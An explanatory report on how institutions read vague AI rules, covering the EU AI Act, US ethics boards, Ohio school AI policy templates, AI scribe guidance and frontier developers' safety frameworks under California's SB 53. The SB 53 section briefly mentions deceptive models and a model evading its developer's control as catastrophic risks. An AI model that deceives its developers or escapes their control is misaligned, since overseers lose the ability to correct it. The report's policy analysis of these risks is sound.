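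We also can't tell from one startup how other companies behave. This startup had keen managers, existing certificates and an officer with a professional stake in the workshop's success. Colleagues may also have been kinder to Jarvers than they would have been to a stranger. To offset this, an outside co-facilitator took separate notes, and Papakyriakopoulos had no connection to the company. Even in these favourable conditions, seven of the eight participants said afterwards that AI governance competed with product improvements for time and money.

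### Waiting until someone checks

*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, reports similar doubts among larger companies. The researchers carried out 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and held a workshop with 15 participants. The companies worked in fields such as banking, healthcare, manufacturing and law, and civil society organisations also took part.

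Companies generally liked the EU AI Act's idea of stricter rules for riskier uses but could not always tell which rules applied to them. One interviewee asked, "Are we prohibited, high risk or are we low risk?", and explained that the answer affected how much time, money and effort a product needed. An engineering company was still waiting for the EU's promised examples of where high risk begins. Some companies avoided uses that might be high-risk, even when this lost them business.

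Others tried to pass the question to someone else. Tiplu sells software to healthcare organisations, including a tool that helps write medical letters. Its head of compliance had seen tenders that required a product to meet every legal requirement that might apply, now or in the future. A hospital that writes such a clause gets a promise of compliance without interpreting the rules itself. The supplier can't fully interpret them for the hospital either. Someone at Jungheinrich, a German forklift maker, called this a "chicken-and-egg problem" because the provider can't give its customer all the necessary information without knowing what the customer will use the system for.

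Many companies also waited while some countries still had no authority to enforce the Act. Tiplu's head of compliance openly wondered which duties to start on and which to postpone in favour of new products. Maria Zerhusen, head of research at the hiring software company Empion, complained that taking the Act seriously put companies at a disadvantage to those that ignored it. Hacker and colleagues call some of this behaviour calculated non-compliance. Such companies may understand the rule perfectly well, like the New York employers that paid for audits and did not post them.

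Interviewees had reasons to stress confusion when describing such choices. Many spoke under their company's name, and it is easier to say on the record that a rule is unclear than that it is expensive. The European Commission was also preparing to amend the Act, and published its proposal on 19 November 2025. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study. A civil society interviewee said that businesses had helped cause the delays they were now complaining about. This doesn't mean the confusion was false, and Jarvers's developers, who had less to gain, also found that the requirements "could mean everything and nothing". But the interviews can't show which companies were unable to interpret the Act and which preferred not to.

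The high-risk duties were postponed in July 2026, so the companies that had waited turned out to be right in practical terms, and some may wait again under the new deadline.

### Box-ticking in 21 earlier studies

*Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 studies of how public bodies had tried to use AI responsibly, selected from 1,301 documents found in a March 2024 literature search. The 21 include none of the studies described above, so the review is a separate check on whether the patterns above are common. The studies cover 75 measures, such as audits, training courses, ethics boards and tools that explain an AI system's output. For each measure, the reviewers recorded the setting, how people responded and what resulted.

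Symbolic compliance recurs in the studies. Three of them examined audits, which led staff to deal with problems in advance where regulation was strong and the organisation had the capacity. In an organisation with fragmented responsibilities, the audit gave outsiders more information but made nobody answerable. In three other studies, impact assessments improved transparency and privacy while staff were designing a system but lost their effect once it was in use, because the organisation put completing documents ahead of acting on them. This fits the startup's worry about paperwork and the Tanzanian committees' complete forms.

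The review also describes a risk of training, which many institutions treat as the safe choice. Courses helped some staff interpret an AI system's output, but elsewhere they made staff rely on the system more and question it less.

However, the reviewers most often recorded people challenging or overseeing a system (19 times) and learning from experience (14 times), rather than box-ticking. Much of the disappointment came from sincere efforts that lacked authority or follow-up. For instance, ethics boards sometimes gave good advice that staff were not required to follow.

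These counts need some caution. The original studies rarely explained why a measure had worked or failed, so the reviewers often had to infer it. If a reviewer called an audit symbolic partly because it changed nothing, that label can't explain why it changed nothing. The sample leans towards rich Western countries, with nine studies from Scandinavia, where public trust is high and officials may find it easier to be open about failures. The search took place in early 2024, so most of the measures came before the AI rules in this field took effect. The review is therefore better evidence on how public bodies handle responsible AI in general than on how they read binding text.

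### Institutions that seemed to interpret well

A few institutions in these studies turned general wording into something workable, or say that they did.

| Institution | What helped | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| The startup | A governance officer, a supportive technology chief and paid time for the team | The officer co-wrote the study |
| N26, an online bank | German banking rules already required much of the same risk management | The bank's own account, given while it was asking for less duplication |
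| Empion | Early risk analysis, and documentation as a normal part of engineering | The company's own account |
| UK councils with university partners | Outside researchers to work with | The participant who praised them judged by pace |
| Ethics board of AuroraAI, a Finnish government AI programme | Members from several disciplines, with a real project to advise | The project set it up late, which limited its influence |

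Size doesn't explain which institutions are on the list, since the startup had about ten people in development and related jobs. Several of these institutions had someone whose job included interpreting the rule and who could reach the people able to change the product. This matches what Kalev and colleagues found about diversity programmes. The startup's officer had already been interpreting the rule alone, and most colleagues knew little about this work until the workshop. A single expert may therefore interpret a rule soundly but be unable to get anyone else to follow that interpretation.

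N26 and the startup also benefited from their earlier obligations. N26 told Hacker and colleagues that the AI Act's conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the rules, overlapped by about 90% with what German banking supervision already required. A regulated bank can treat a new duty as an addition to an old one, while a school or small council usually has no such starting point. Staff who do this risk missing what is different about the new duty, though N26 did identify human oversight as something to add.

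Councils can get some of the same help from one another. The Local Government Association offers a checklist for councils to use before buying AI, and participants valued hearing how other councils had handled similar tools. One participant said that authorities with university partners were moving "at a greater pace". That participant sat on a collaboration group, and the researchers who reported the remark work at universities, so both may be inclined to favour such partnerships. A council can also adopt AI quickly without interpreting the principles well.

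The Finnish board is a more modest success, but its discussions did support the use of anonymised data in the programme. The evidence that the startup, N26 and Empion read the Act correctly is mostly their own confidence. A supervisor could test their reading by asking each of them to classify the same product and explain why.

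## Whether different readers reach the same answer on the same case

Two hospitals may apply the same rule differently because they own different software or use the same score for different decisions. Inventories, audits and surveys can rarely rule this out, but a researcher can do so by giving several people the same rule and the same description of one AI system. If their answers still differ, the cause must be the rule's wording, the readers themselves, or gaps in the description that each reader filled differently.

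The pattern of disagreement helps to separate these causes. If readers agree on most systems and disagree on the same few, the cause is probably the wording or the descriptions. If one reader is stricter than the rest on nearly everything, the cause is probably that reader. The official readings of New York's 32 published bias audits were a comparison of this kind, but with only two readers.

### Agreement beyond chance

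Suppose two reviewers sort ten systems into covered and not covered, and agree on eight. Some of that agreement would happen even if both were guessing. If each calls half of the systems covered, they will both say "covered" by luck 25% of the time and both say "not covered" another 25%, so chance alone produces 50% agreement. The corrected score is the improvement they achieved over chance, divided by the largest improvement possible:

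(0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two reviewers, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of reviewers. On a graded scale, it can also treat ratings of 1 and 5 as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5.

Researchers disagree on how high a score should be. Krippendorff considers 0.8 satisfactory and allows only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8. Landis and Koch, whose labels are also common, call anything above about 0.6 "substantial". A score of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" by their labels but too low for even tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard.

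The correction can also mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. If both reviewers call nine of the ten systems covered and again agree on eight, chance alone would give 82% agreement, and the score falls to −0.11. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, where five AI ethics experts checked 15 facts that a program had extracted from the documents of two AI systems. The experts accepted the facts in 62 of 72 answers, yet alpha was −0.03.

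### Legal experts reading the same documents

The most detailed test of agreement on the EU AI Act comes from *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025). Its six readers were lawyers, law graduates or law students who named regulation as a specialism. After a training session on the Act, they received 120 excerpts of technical documentation. Each excerpt described a fictional high-risk system, such as a credit-scoring or exam-monitoring tool, and concerned one article of the Act. Three readers scored each excerpt for the probability that the system complied, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

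Alpha was 0.651, just under Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. Two readers caused much of the disagreement, because one tended to score low and the other high. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept both in the main analysis because removing people after seeing their answers would have inflated the result.

This suggests that much of the disagreement came from how strict the readers were, and less from confusion about particular passages. Some of it may not concern the law, because two people can see the same flaw and differ on whether it deserves a 2 or a 3. But strictness would matter outside a study, because a company usually gets one reader, and whether it thinks it complies could depend on how strict that reader is.

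The readers differed most on Article 10, which covers data, and Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 10 requires data that are "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors, so each reader has to decide how much is enough. Even on these articles, the typical spread was only about 0.6 of a point. The widest split was over risk management in a credit-scoring system, which one reader scored 1 and the other two scored 5.

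Real documents might produce more disagreement. A language model wrote the excerpts, with instructions to build a breach into about two-thirds of them, so many cases were probably clearer than those a compliance officer sees. The readers also knew that every system was high-risk, so they did not have to decide which systems were in scope.

Marino and colleagues gave the same task to ten language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, gave scores within one point of the middle expert's on 113 of the 120 excerpts, and newer models are much stronger. A council with no lawyer could therefore get roughly the middle expert's answer cheaply if it had good documentation to give the model. The comparison can't show that the middle expert was right, because no court had yet interpreted these articles.

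### Which systems count as high-risk

appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, tried to classify 106 business systems under drafts of the EU AI Act. According to its *AI Act* (2023), 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were unclear. One system might have been prohibited.

The doubts were concentrated in certain subjects. Nine of the ten personnel tools were clearly high-risk, while seven of the ten accounting and finance tools were unclear. One reason was that the drafts did not make clear whether a company acts "on behalf of a public authority" when, for instance, the law obliges it to look for money laundering.

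The 40% figure measures one working group's uncertainty. It can't show how often different readers would disagree, which appliedAI asked the European institutions about but didn't test. The institutions seemed less concerned and indicated to appliedAI that most of the unclear cases could fall into the lower category. The initiative also wanted more precise rules, so it had some reason to stress the doubts.

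*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a follow-up by the appliedAI Institute for Europe under the final Act, could not classify 69 of 628 German AI startups (11%). The drop from 40% is weak evidence that the final text is clearer, because the second study covered different systems and relied on the startups' websites to describe them. It also left out the exemptions for systems that pose no significant risk despite having a listed use, and these exemptions require some of the hardest judgements in the Act.

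Five language models voted on each product in that study, and two people then checked the result. The reviewers changed the category of 58 of the 559 startups they could classify, moving 49 of them from high-risk to low-risk. They could see the models' answer, which probably made them more likely to agree with it. The institute did not publish how often the two reviewers agreed with each other before discussing a case.

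Some of the uncertainty came from not knowing how a customer would use a product. For example, software that plans shifts from expected customer numbers might be low-risk, but the same kind of software could easily be high-risk if it used the characteristics of individual employees. The employer knows which data it uses, but a reviewer can't tell from the vendor's website.

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues asked five ethics experts to classify the same systems. All five agreed that a tool for ranking job applicants' résumés was high-risk. They disagreed about a second system, which marks out body parts on medical scans and predicts statistics about the patient's body. Three called it high-risk, one thought it was prohibited, and one could not tell. Whether the system is classed as high-risk or prohibited could decide whether a hospital documents it or has to stop using it.

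The researchers picked the scanning tool because its classification was contestable, so the split doesn't show how often experts disagree in general. The experts were not lawyers. They also worked through draft requirements that assumed both systems were high-risk, which may have pushed them towards that answer. Still, the results show that the same people can be unanimous on a use the Act plainly lists and divided on a borderline one.

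Misreadings can also come from knowing a different law. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) watched or logged 78 employees of one large company as they classified AI systems with an online questionnaire. The participants classified their own systems, so the study can't measure agreement between readers. Of the 67 who worked unobserved, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Many of the problems involved other EU product laws, on which the high-risk category partly depends. "Safety component", for instance, is defined differently in the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules. An engineer used to the machinery definition could apply it under the AI Act without noticing, much as Spillane's sensemaking account would predict.

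### One study, forty-three ethics decisions

The longest record of same-case comparisons comes from institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on people at US institutions. For decades, researchers who ran a study at several hospitals often had to submit the same plan to each hospital's board, and so ended up comparing the boards. The study of Tanzania's ethics committees did not compare how different committees handled the same case.

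Green and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, submitted one low-risk study to 43 US Department of Veterans Affairs sites, all subject to the same federal regulations.

| Decision on the same study | Sites |
|---|---|
| Exempt from review | 1 |
| Expedited review, without a full committee meeting | 10 |
| Full committee review | 31 |
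| Rejected as too risky | 1 |

Two of these sites picked at random would have made different decisions about 44% of the time. Approval took from 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286. Most sites sent the application back at least once, usually to change the wording of the consent form, and few asked for a change to the research itself.

Smaller comparisons found much the same. *Variation in local institutional review board evaluations* describes a study of safety in heart surgery at five hospitals. One board exempted the study, while another required full committee review and verbal consent from patients and operating-room staff. Approval took between six weeks and six months. *The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* reports that nine sites in another study exchanged more than 15,000 pages, about 1,700 per site, without substantially changing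 the essential procedures. That review looks like a formality, although the study may have been safe from the start and needed no changes.

Some of this variation was legitimate. The federal regulations set a minimum, so a hospital that insisted on full review may have understood them correctly and chosen to be stricter. Much of the delay came from lost paperwork and absent staff. The published cases probably exaggerate the problem too, because researchers whose applications were approved easily had little reason to write about the process.

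Even so, the boards cast serious doubt on the idea that readers come to agree on a vague rule over time. By 2006, they had applied federal rules for decades, with permanent members and a duty to decide, yet one board could still exempt a study that another rejected. However, they mostly saw only their own decisions, so they lacked the regular comparison that Sabel and Zeitlin consider essential for learning. Instead of waiting for the boards to agree, the US government has since 2020 required most federally funded studies at several US sites to use a single board.

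### Whether more specific wording brings readers together

If vague wording causes disagreement, readers given a more specific version of the same rule should disagree less. The cleanest test would give officials the same cases and randomly assign each of them the vague or the specific version. In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) ran something close to this test on a draft of the AI Act.

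Sixteen people, seven with a legal background, sorted AI systems into the draft's four risk categories. Each person classified four systems using the draft's provisions, then four others using a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that leads to a category. Half of the eight systems were obvious cases that the draft discussed, such as a spam filter. The rest were hard cases from the research literature, such as a device that detects a tired lorry driver and plays a sound to keep them driving.

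| Readers | Obvious cases, text only | Obvious cases, with tree | Hard cases, text only | Hard cases, with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal background | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Other backgrounds | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| Everyone | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The alpha scores are all low. The tree helped people without legal training agree on the obvious cases, but it lowered agreement on the hard ones for both groups. Accuracy on the obvious cases rose from 66% to 72%, a gain of two correct answers out of 32.

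The tree gave readers a sequence of questions but kept the draft's vague terms. Its first question was whether the system could cause "significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values", and one participant asked when harm becomes significant. When readers classified a tool that recognises patients' emotions, nearly half saw no significant breach of rights and reached limited risk, while the others reached high risk. Several participants who specialised in ethics tended to call every system prohibited. A tree may split readers on hard cases because it makes them answer yes or no on the vaguest point and then sends them down separate branches.

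With so few readers, differences of this size could easily be chance. Everyone also used the tree second, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. The tree reorganised vague wording without replacing it, so the experiment is better evidence about checklists than about precise rules.

*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) compared wording more directly, in an experiment that asked experienced financial managers how to report a lease under either a more or a less precise standard. Managers with the more precise standard were more likely to choose the treatment that made the company's finances look better. An exact threshold lets a company see how close to the line it can go, as the employer with the 33% hiring formula could under New York's rules. A vaguer standard may leave managers worried about how a regulator will judge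 them. The experiment concerned the direction of the managers' choices, not how far they agreed with one another, but it is a reason to doubt that precision always improves compliance.

Readers can also learn to agree without any change to the text. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026), four people with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted 87 requirements of the AI Act by whether they concerned AI risks, processes or documents. They first practised on 21 of them, discussed their differences, rewrote their instructions and repeated the exercise until their agreement scores reached 0.61. This shows that discussion can produce agreement, but not that a court would give the same answer. Compliance officers at unrelated hospitals usually can't meet to resolve their differences this way.

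In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, with examples from various sectors, and invited comments until 23 June, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. These examples could be used in a better experiment. A researcher could give half of a group of council officers the Act alone and the other half the Act with the examples, then ask both halves to classify the same systems. Some of those systems should not appear in the examples, because agreement on the listed ones would show only that officers can look up the answer.

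### Readers with time and nothing at stake

The readers in these AI studies were lawyers, academics, engineers and employees of a large company, not staff of small hospitals or councils. Several received training or had an hour or more with the material, and most had a written description of the system. A council officer might have ten minutes and a sales brochure. If workload theories are right, such officials would disagree more than the experts did. But they might disagree less if they all asked the same vendor or law firm.

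Study participants also gain nothing by choosing one answer over another, whereas an employer or agency that decides a rule doesn't apply avoids an audit or an impact assessment. Such incentives push employers and agencies toward the same answer, so they can agree closely on a poor reading. For example, if every employer in a city concluded that the law didn't cover its software, the law would protect nobody.

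## How borrowed documents become informal standards

Two council officers who ask the same vendor what an AI rule means will probably interpret it the same way. Shared interpretations often spread through copied documents. An institution that can't interpret a rule copies a policy from a law firm, a professional association or a company that sells policy text, and other institutions copy the same policy. The policy becomes an informal norm as customers put its terms into their contracts, auditors ask to see it, and perhaps a regulator accepts it as good enough.

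Researchers can trace this process by comparing institutions' documents. Identical wording shows copying, and shared mistakes show it best, because two offices rarely make the same mistake independently. But the institutions may all have copied the law, so the best sign of an informal standard is a shared requirement or threshold that the law doesn't contain. The process is complete if a regulator later endorses that requirement or threshold.

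### Ohio's school AI policies

An Ohio law that took effect in September 2025 gave every school district, community (charter) school and STEM school until 1 July 2026 to adopt an AI policy. *Artificial intelligence policy* (Ohio Revised Code, 2025) does not specify what a district's policy must cover, and it lets districts adopt the state education department's model policy. The law firm KJK advises in *Ohio's July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026) that a district can comply by adopting the model word for word.

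The model is itself partly borrowed. Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI in Education* (2025) takes its definition of AI from a federal statute, its definition of an AI tool from an Ohio School Boards Association sample policy, and its definition of generative AI from a Kent State University rule on cheating and plagiarism. The Kent State definition excludes autocomplete and grammar suggestions, which suits a university that doesn't want to punish students for accepting a spelling correction. The exclusion may suit a school less well, although the model's privacy rules cover AI of every kind.

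There seems to be no statewide count of districts that adopted the model unchanged, but a few policies show how the text spread. Neola, a policy service for school boards, issued the template *Artificial Intelligence ("AI")* (2024) in September 2024, a year before the law took effect. The Niles school board adopted *Artificial Intelligence ("AI")* (2024) that November, and Perry's board adopted *Artificial Intelligence ("AI")* (2025) the following March. After the state published its model, both boards revised their policies within a month of each other in spring 2026.

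The revised policies are mostly the state's text above a Neola copyright notice. Both include the state's side note that districts "may want to consider" another organisation's model policy, so advice to the boards is now part of their own policies. Both also have the same stray quotation mark at the end of a definition. However, the boards did not simply copy the state.

| Subject | State model | Perry | Niles |
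|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that AI drives | People stay "at the core" of them | A human must review all of them | A human must review all of them |
| Who makes sure AI is safe | Nobody in particular | The superintendent | The superintendent, with a technology supervisor in charge of compliance |
| Homework that needs a tool the district can't provide | Banned | No such ban | Banned, along with any tool the district doesn't provide |
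| Which AI tools are allowed | Approved tools | Approved tools | Approved "Closed AI" tools only |
| Penalties | Left to existing discipline policies | Left to existing discipline policies | Up to expulsion for students and dismissal for staff |

The human review requirement is the best candidate for an informal norm. It appears in both policies and in *Artificial Intelligence ("AI")* (2024), which another Ohio governing board revised in the same month as Niles, but not in the law or the state's model. Read literally, it would require a person to review every message that an AI spam filter blocks. It would fully meet the definition of an informal norm only if school staff believed the law required such reviews, and the documents can't show what staff believe.

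Neola's editing improved the state's model in places. The state said districts "should" specify procedures for investigating misuse, while Neola's text requires the superintendent to do so. Kalev and colleagues found that putting someone in charge mattered in diversity programmes, so this change may help. But the superintendent must also verify that the AI's design is safe, and few could do that for a product bought from a vendor.

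The "Closed AI" rule in Niles shows how a borrowed text can also spread a misunderstanding. The policy describes open AI models, whose developers share the code or the learned parameters, as less reliable than closed ones and more likely to leak data. Yet a school could run an open model on its own computers without sending data to anyone. Consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT are closed, and KJK warns that their standard terms don't meet federal requirements for protecting student records. The policy advises against open tools "in districts", in the plural, so Niles probably didn't write the passage for itself. A committee must still approve each tool, which limits the damage.

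Other boards also kept much of the state's language. Franklin Local Schools reworded the statement of purpose but kept the definition of AI. Signal Cleveland reported that Cleveland's board voted a week before the deadline for a policy with entire sections that match the model. The district goes beyond what the shared text requires by blocking unapproved AI tools on its wifi. Still, a student who read the policy could not tell whether the district would bring AI into classrooms or just let teachers use it. Victor Lee, a Stanford researcher who studies AI in schools, thought the state's model covered some of the main issues but wanted it to explain what "AI literacy" meant for students and for teachers.

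Districts with similar policies may behave differently. *How are central Ohio school districts implementing the state's AI policy requirement?* (Haq, 2026) reported that each district was carrying out the requirement in its own way. Columbus, for example, has a policy with the same number as Neola's, 7540.09, and chose Microsoft Copilot as its main AI service. A researcher who compared only the policies would overestimate how much the districts agreed.

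KJK also lists what the model leaves out, including software that claims to detect AI-written essays. One study the firm cites found that these detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers. Neither Perry's policy nor Niles's mentions detectors, so a teacher in either district could treat a high score as proof of cheating. KJK sells policy reviews, so it benefits if districts worry about gaps, but anyone can check this one by reading the policies.

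In California, by contrast, a statewide court rule that took effect in September 2025 requires any court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on it. The rule sets much of the content, such as a ban on entering confidential information into public AI systems and a duty to check accuracy. Courts can also copy a model policy, and, as in Ohio, nobody seems to have counted how many adopted it unchanged. Even if most did, shared wording would be weaker evidence of an informal norm than in Ohio, because the courts would partly be copying the law.

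### Advice to hospitals

*Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, a guide from the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, recommended that hospitals under the federal duty on clinical tools write policies and document their "reasonable efforts". It did not provide a finished policy, but its options included a checklist or form for each assessment, policies for detecting discriminatory effects, procedures for using algorithms, and staff training.

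The regulation requires only reasonable efforts to find tools that might discriminate and to reduce the risk, not a checklist. A hospital could complete a form for every tool without changing any of them.

The advice does have some official basis. McDermott Will & Emery explains that the Office for Civil Rights may consider whether a hospital has a process for evaluating its tools, and a folder of completed forms is an easy way to prove it has one. Community banks that validated their models every year reasoned similarly. But the office may also consider the hospital's size and resources, whether it customised the tool or used it as the developer intended, and whether the developer had warned it about discrimination. If a hospital records such a warning on a form and does nothing, the form could count against it.

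Some of these documents could have existed anyway, because most hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 already had a committee to evaluate it. The law firm's guide can't show whether any hospital followed its advice. If an investigator accepted the forms as proof of reasonable efforts, that would be the last step in the sequence Edelman described in employment law, where courts came to defer to employers' own procedures.

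The Joint Commission may have more influence because it accredits most US hospitals. In September 2025 it published voluntary guidance on responsible AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry-led group. The guidance makes much the same recommendations as the law firm, including governance policies, bias assessment, monitoring and training. Hospitals don't have to follow it, but they have to satisfy the Commission's inspectors on other matters, so a compliance officer could sensibly treat it as a preview of what inspectors will look for.

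### What guidance on AI note-taking leaves out

Official bodies can also agree on a duty without defining it. AI scribes are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official English-language documents that affect their use, 13 of which addressed scribes directly. Much of this guidance rests on the assumption that the AI's text is only a draft until a clinician has checked and approved it, which Atiku calls the "drafting fiction".

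The guidance on scribes treats this check as the main safeguard, but few of the documents specify how long a careful check takes or how a clinic should protect time for it. The guidance also often doesn't specify whether clinicians should compare the draft with the transcript, the recording or their own memory. The errors can be hard to spot. Australian guidance warns that a scribe can invent a diagnosis, and a Welsh health board warns that one can turn "does" into "does not". Testers in south-west England found errors in summaries from every product they tried, and found that accuracy changed as suppliers updated their software.

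Suppose a scribe saves a doctor three minutes of typing per patient, and carefully checking each note takes two minutes. Over 20 patients, the doctor saves 60 minutes of typing and spends 40 checking, a net gain of 20 minutes. If the clinic fills the whole hour with extra appointments, the doctor is 40 minutes short, and the check is the easiest thing to shorten. The clinic could still truthfully report that a clinician reviews every note.

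Several of the documents let patients refuse an AI scribe without any loss of care, but few settle who will then write the notes. Saskatchewan's checklist is an exception and includes a question about whether staff are available to do it. The documents also note that scribes may work less well for some accents or for people with limited English, but Atiku found none that specify how large the gap in performance must be before a clinic should stop using one.

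Official bodies differ in how far they let institutions rely on another organisation's judgement. Guidance in Manitoba strongly advises clinics to choose from a national list of nine approved vendors. Ontario's privacy commissioner warns that providers using an approved vendor must still make their own checks. A clinic in Manitoba might easily assume that choosing a listed vendor is enough, although a vendor's place on the list can't show that a particular note is correct.

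A simple search for common terms could have made the documents Atiku studied look far more alike than they were. Atiku's first round of coding produced 714 cases in which a document seemed to address one of 17 subjects, such as consent or monitoring. On rereading, Atiku kept only 370, removing cases such as headings, general statements of principle, and keywords that referred to something else. Atiku coded the documents alone, so another reader might have kept different cases.

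### Frameworks, standards and contracts

An institution with no template for its own sector may turn to a general one. A common choice is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is voluntary and groups the work of managing AI risk under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital can use it to decide whom to put in charge and which risks to list, but it sets no thresholds for bias or accuracy. The legal scholar Bryan Choi has called NIST documents of this kind "un-standards".

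NIST's work has acquired some legal force. Under an AI law that Texas enacted in 2025, a company can defend itself partly by showing that it substantially complied with NIST's companion guide for generative AI or another recognised framework. The legislature endorsed a voluntary document that organisations were already using, and gave them a legal reason to keep using it.

EU lawmakers planned for technical standards from the start. The AI Act leaves much of the detail of its vaguer duties, such as the one on representative data, to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies. A company that follows their standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. For this reason, Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, expected the standards to become the "de facto legal regime."

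The European Commission can reject these standards and write its own specifications, and the EU's top court has held that standards of this kind form part of EU law, so they are not purely informal. But private bodies draft them, and Kaminski and Selbst object to letting those bodies make decisions about fundamental rights. Both also point out that the standards could be as vague as the Act. A school that buys a high-risk system will mostly encounter the standards through its supplier's paperwork, and may never see the choices behind them.

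Companies can influence such documents while they are still drafts. Over a thousand people and organisations helped write the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to an article that Kaminski and Selbst cite, the companies that make these models had privileged access to the latest text. The Commission approved the Code although several US companies had indicated that they wouldn't sign it. Companies that follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Kaminski and Selbst think companies may later be able to choose between the Code and a formal standard, and pick the easier one.

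Contracts can extend these expectations to organisations that the law doesn't clearly cover. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, describe how EU customers may use questionnaires, warranties and audit clauses to ask African suppliers for evidence of testing and human oversight. A software firm in Nairobi could lose a sale for lacking a document that no law required. Signing such a clause does not by itself bring a supplier under the Act, but that difference may matter little to a small supplier. The study is based on documents and business scenarios, so it shows how this can happen but not how often.

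### Companies with plenty of experts

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, offers a way to check whether institutions interpret rules differently only because they lack expertise. If so, the largest AI developers should mostly agree. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which also covers US state laws, SB 53 requires each large developer of the most capable AI models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do when a model passes a threshold set by the company.

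This duty began as an informal norm. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the legislature found that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice". New York then passed a law with nearly identical text but higher penalties for repeat violations, so legislatures borrow from each other too.

When California enacted SB 53, the developers' existing frameworks already set thresholds for different dangers.

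| Company | Framework in force in September 2025 | Dangers with a capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI that speeds up AI research; deceptive models, on an exploratory basis |
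| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI that speeds up AI research |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks |

These companies agreed on the form of the document and on the danger of biological weapons, but not on much else. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation that September. The companies may have disagreed about the science, or they may have worried about different risks because they sell different products. A shortage of expertise can't explain the difference, since both employ many specialists, and neither can SB 53's wording, since these versions were written before the law applied.

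The companies also had an interest in keeping their promises manageable, and the law gives them another reason to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. Promising less therefore reduces the risk of a fine. But the law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so one maximum fine would be less than 0.2% of a large developer's revenue. Bad publicity may matter more to these companies than the fine.

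SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more precisely than it defines thresholds. Its definition includes a model evading its developer's control, a danger for which Meta's 2025 framework had no threshold. If the companies' later frameworks all cover the dangers in the definition but still set different thresholds, that would suggest that companies disagree less where the law's wording is specific. Researchers need dated copies of the frameworks to check this, because companies can revise them without announcing it. *Silent Revision* (2026) set out to measure such undisclosed changes.

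Datasets used to study compliance can also present norms as law. *OmniCompliance-100K*, a dataset of real-world compliance cases, includes an entry on Mixtral, a model that the French company Mistral released in late 2023. The entry labels the model's sparse documentation a violation of SB 53's finding about best practice. The law did not exist in 2023, and a legislative finding imposes no duty on anyone. A school or clinic that asked a compliance tool trained on such examples could get a confident answer about a rule that never applied to it.

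### Who writes the template

The best argument for borrowing a policy is that districts would often have none otherwise. Only about a quarter of US school districts have an AI policy, according to surveys cited by Signal Cleveland. A small district with no lawyer can get rules on privacy, vendors and academic honesty from Ohio's model policy without paying anyone. Parents can also hold the district to those rules.

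The drawback is that whoever writes the template decides what matters. KJK concentrated on liability, while Chris Serio, an English teacher in Cleveland, wanted students to pass a competency test before using AI. Lawyers are more likely than teachers to write the next template, and vendors benefit from one that makes customers responsible for checking their products. A mistake in a popular template also reaches many institutions, as the passage on open models in Niles's policy may have.

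Borrowing seems safest for matters that are the same everywhere, such as the federal law on student records. It works less well for decisions that depend on the institution, such as how long a doctor has to check a note. In Montana, the state school boards association issued "boilerplate" in 2025, and districts were still deciding how much of it to adopt and modify in June 2026, according to GovTech's *Montana School Boards Gradually Adopt AI Guidelines* (2026). Taking time to discuss the text may be more useful to them than quickly voting to adopt all of it.

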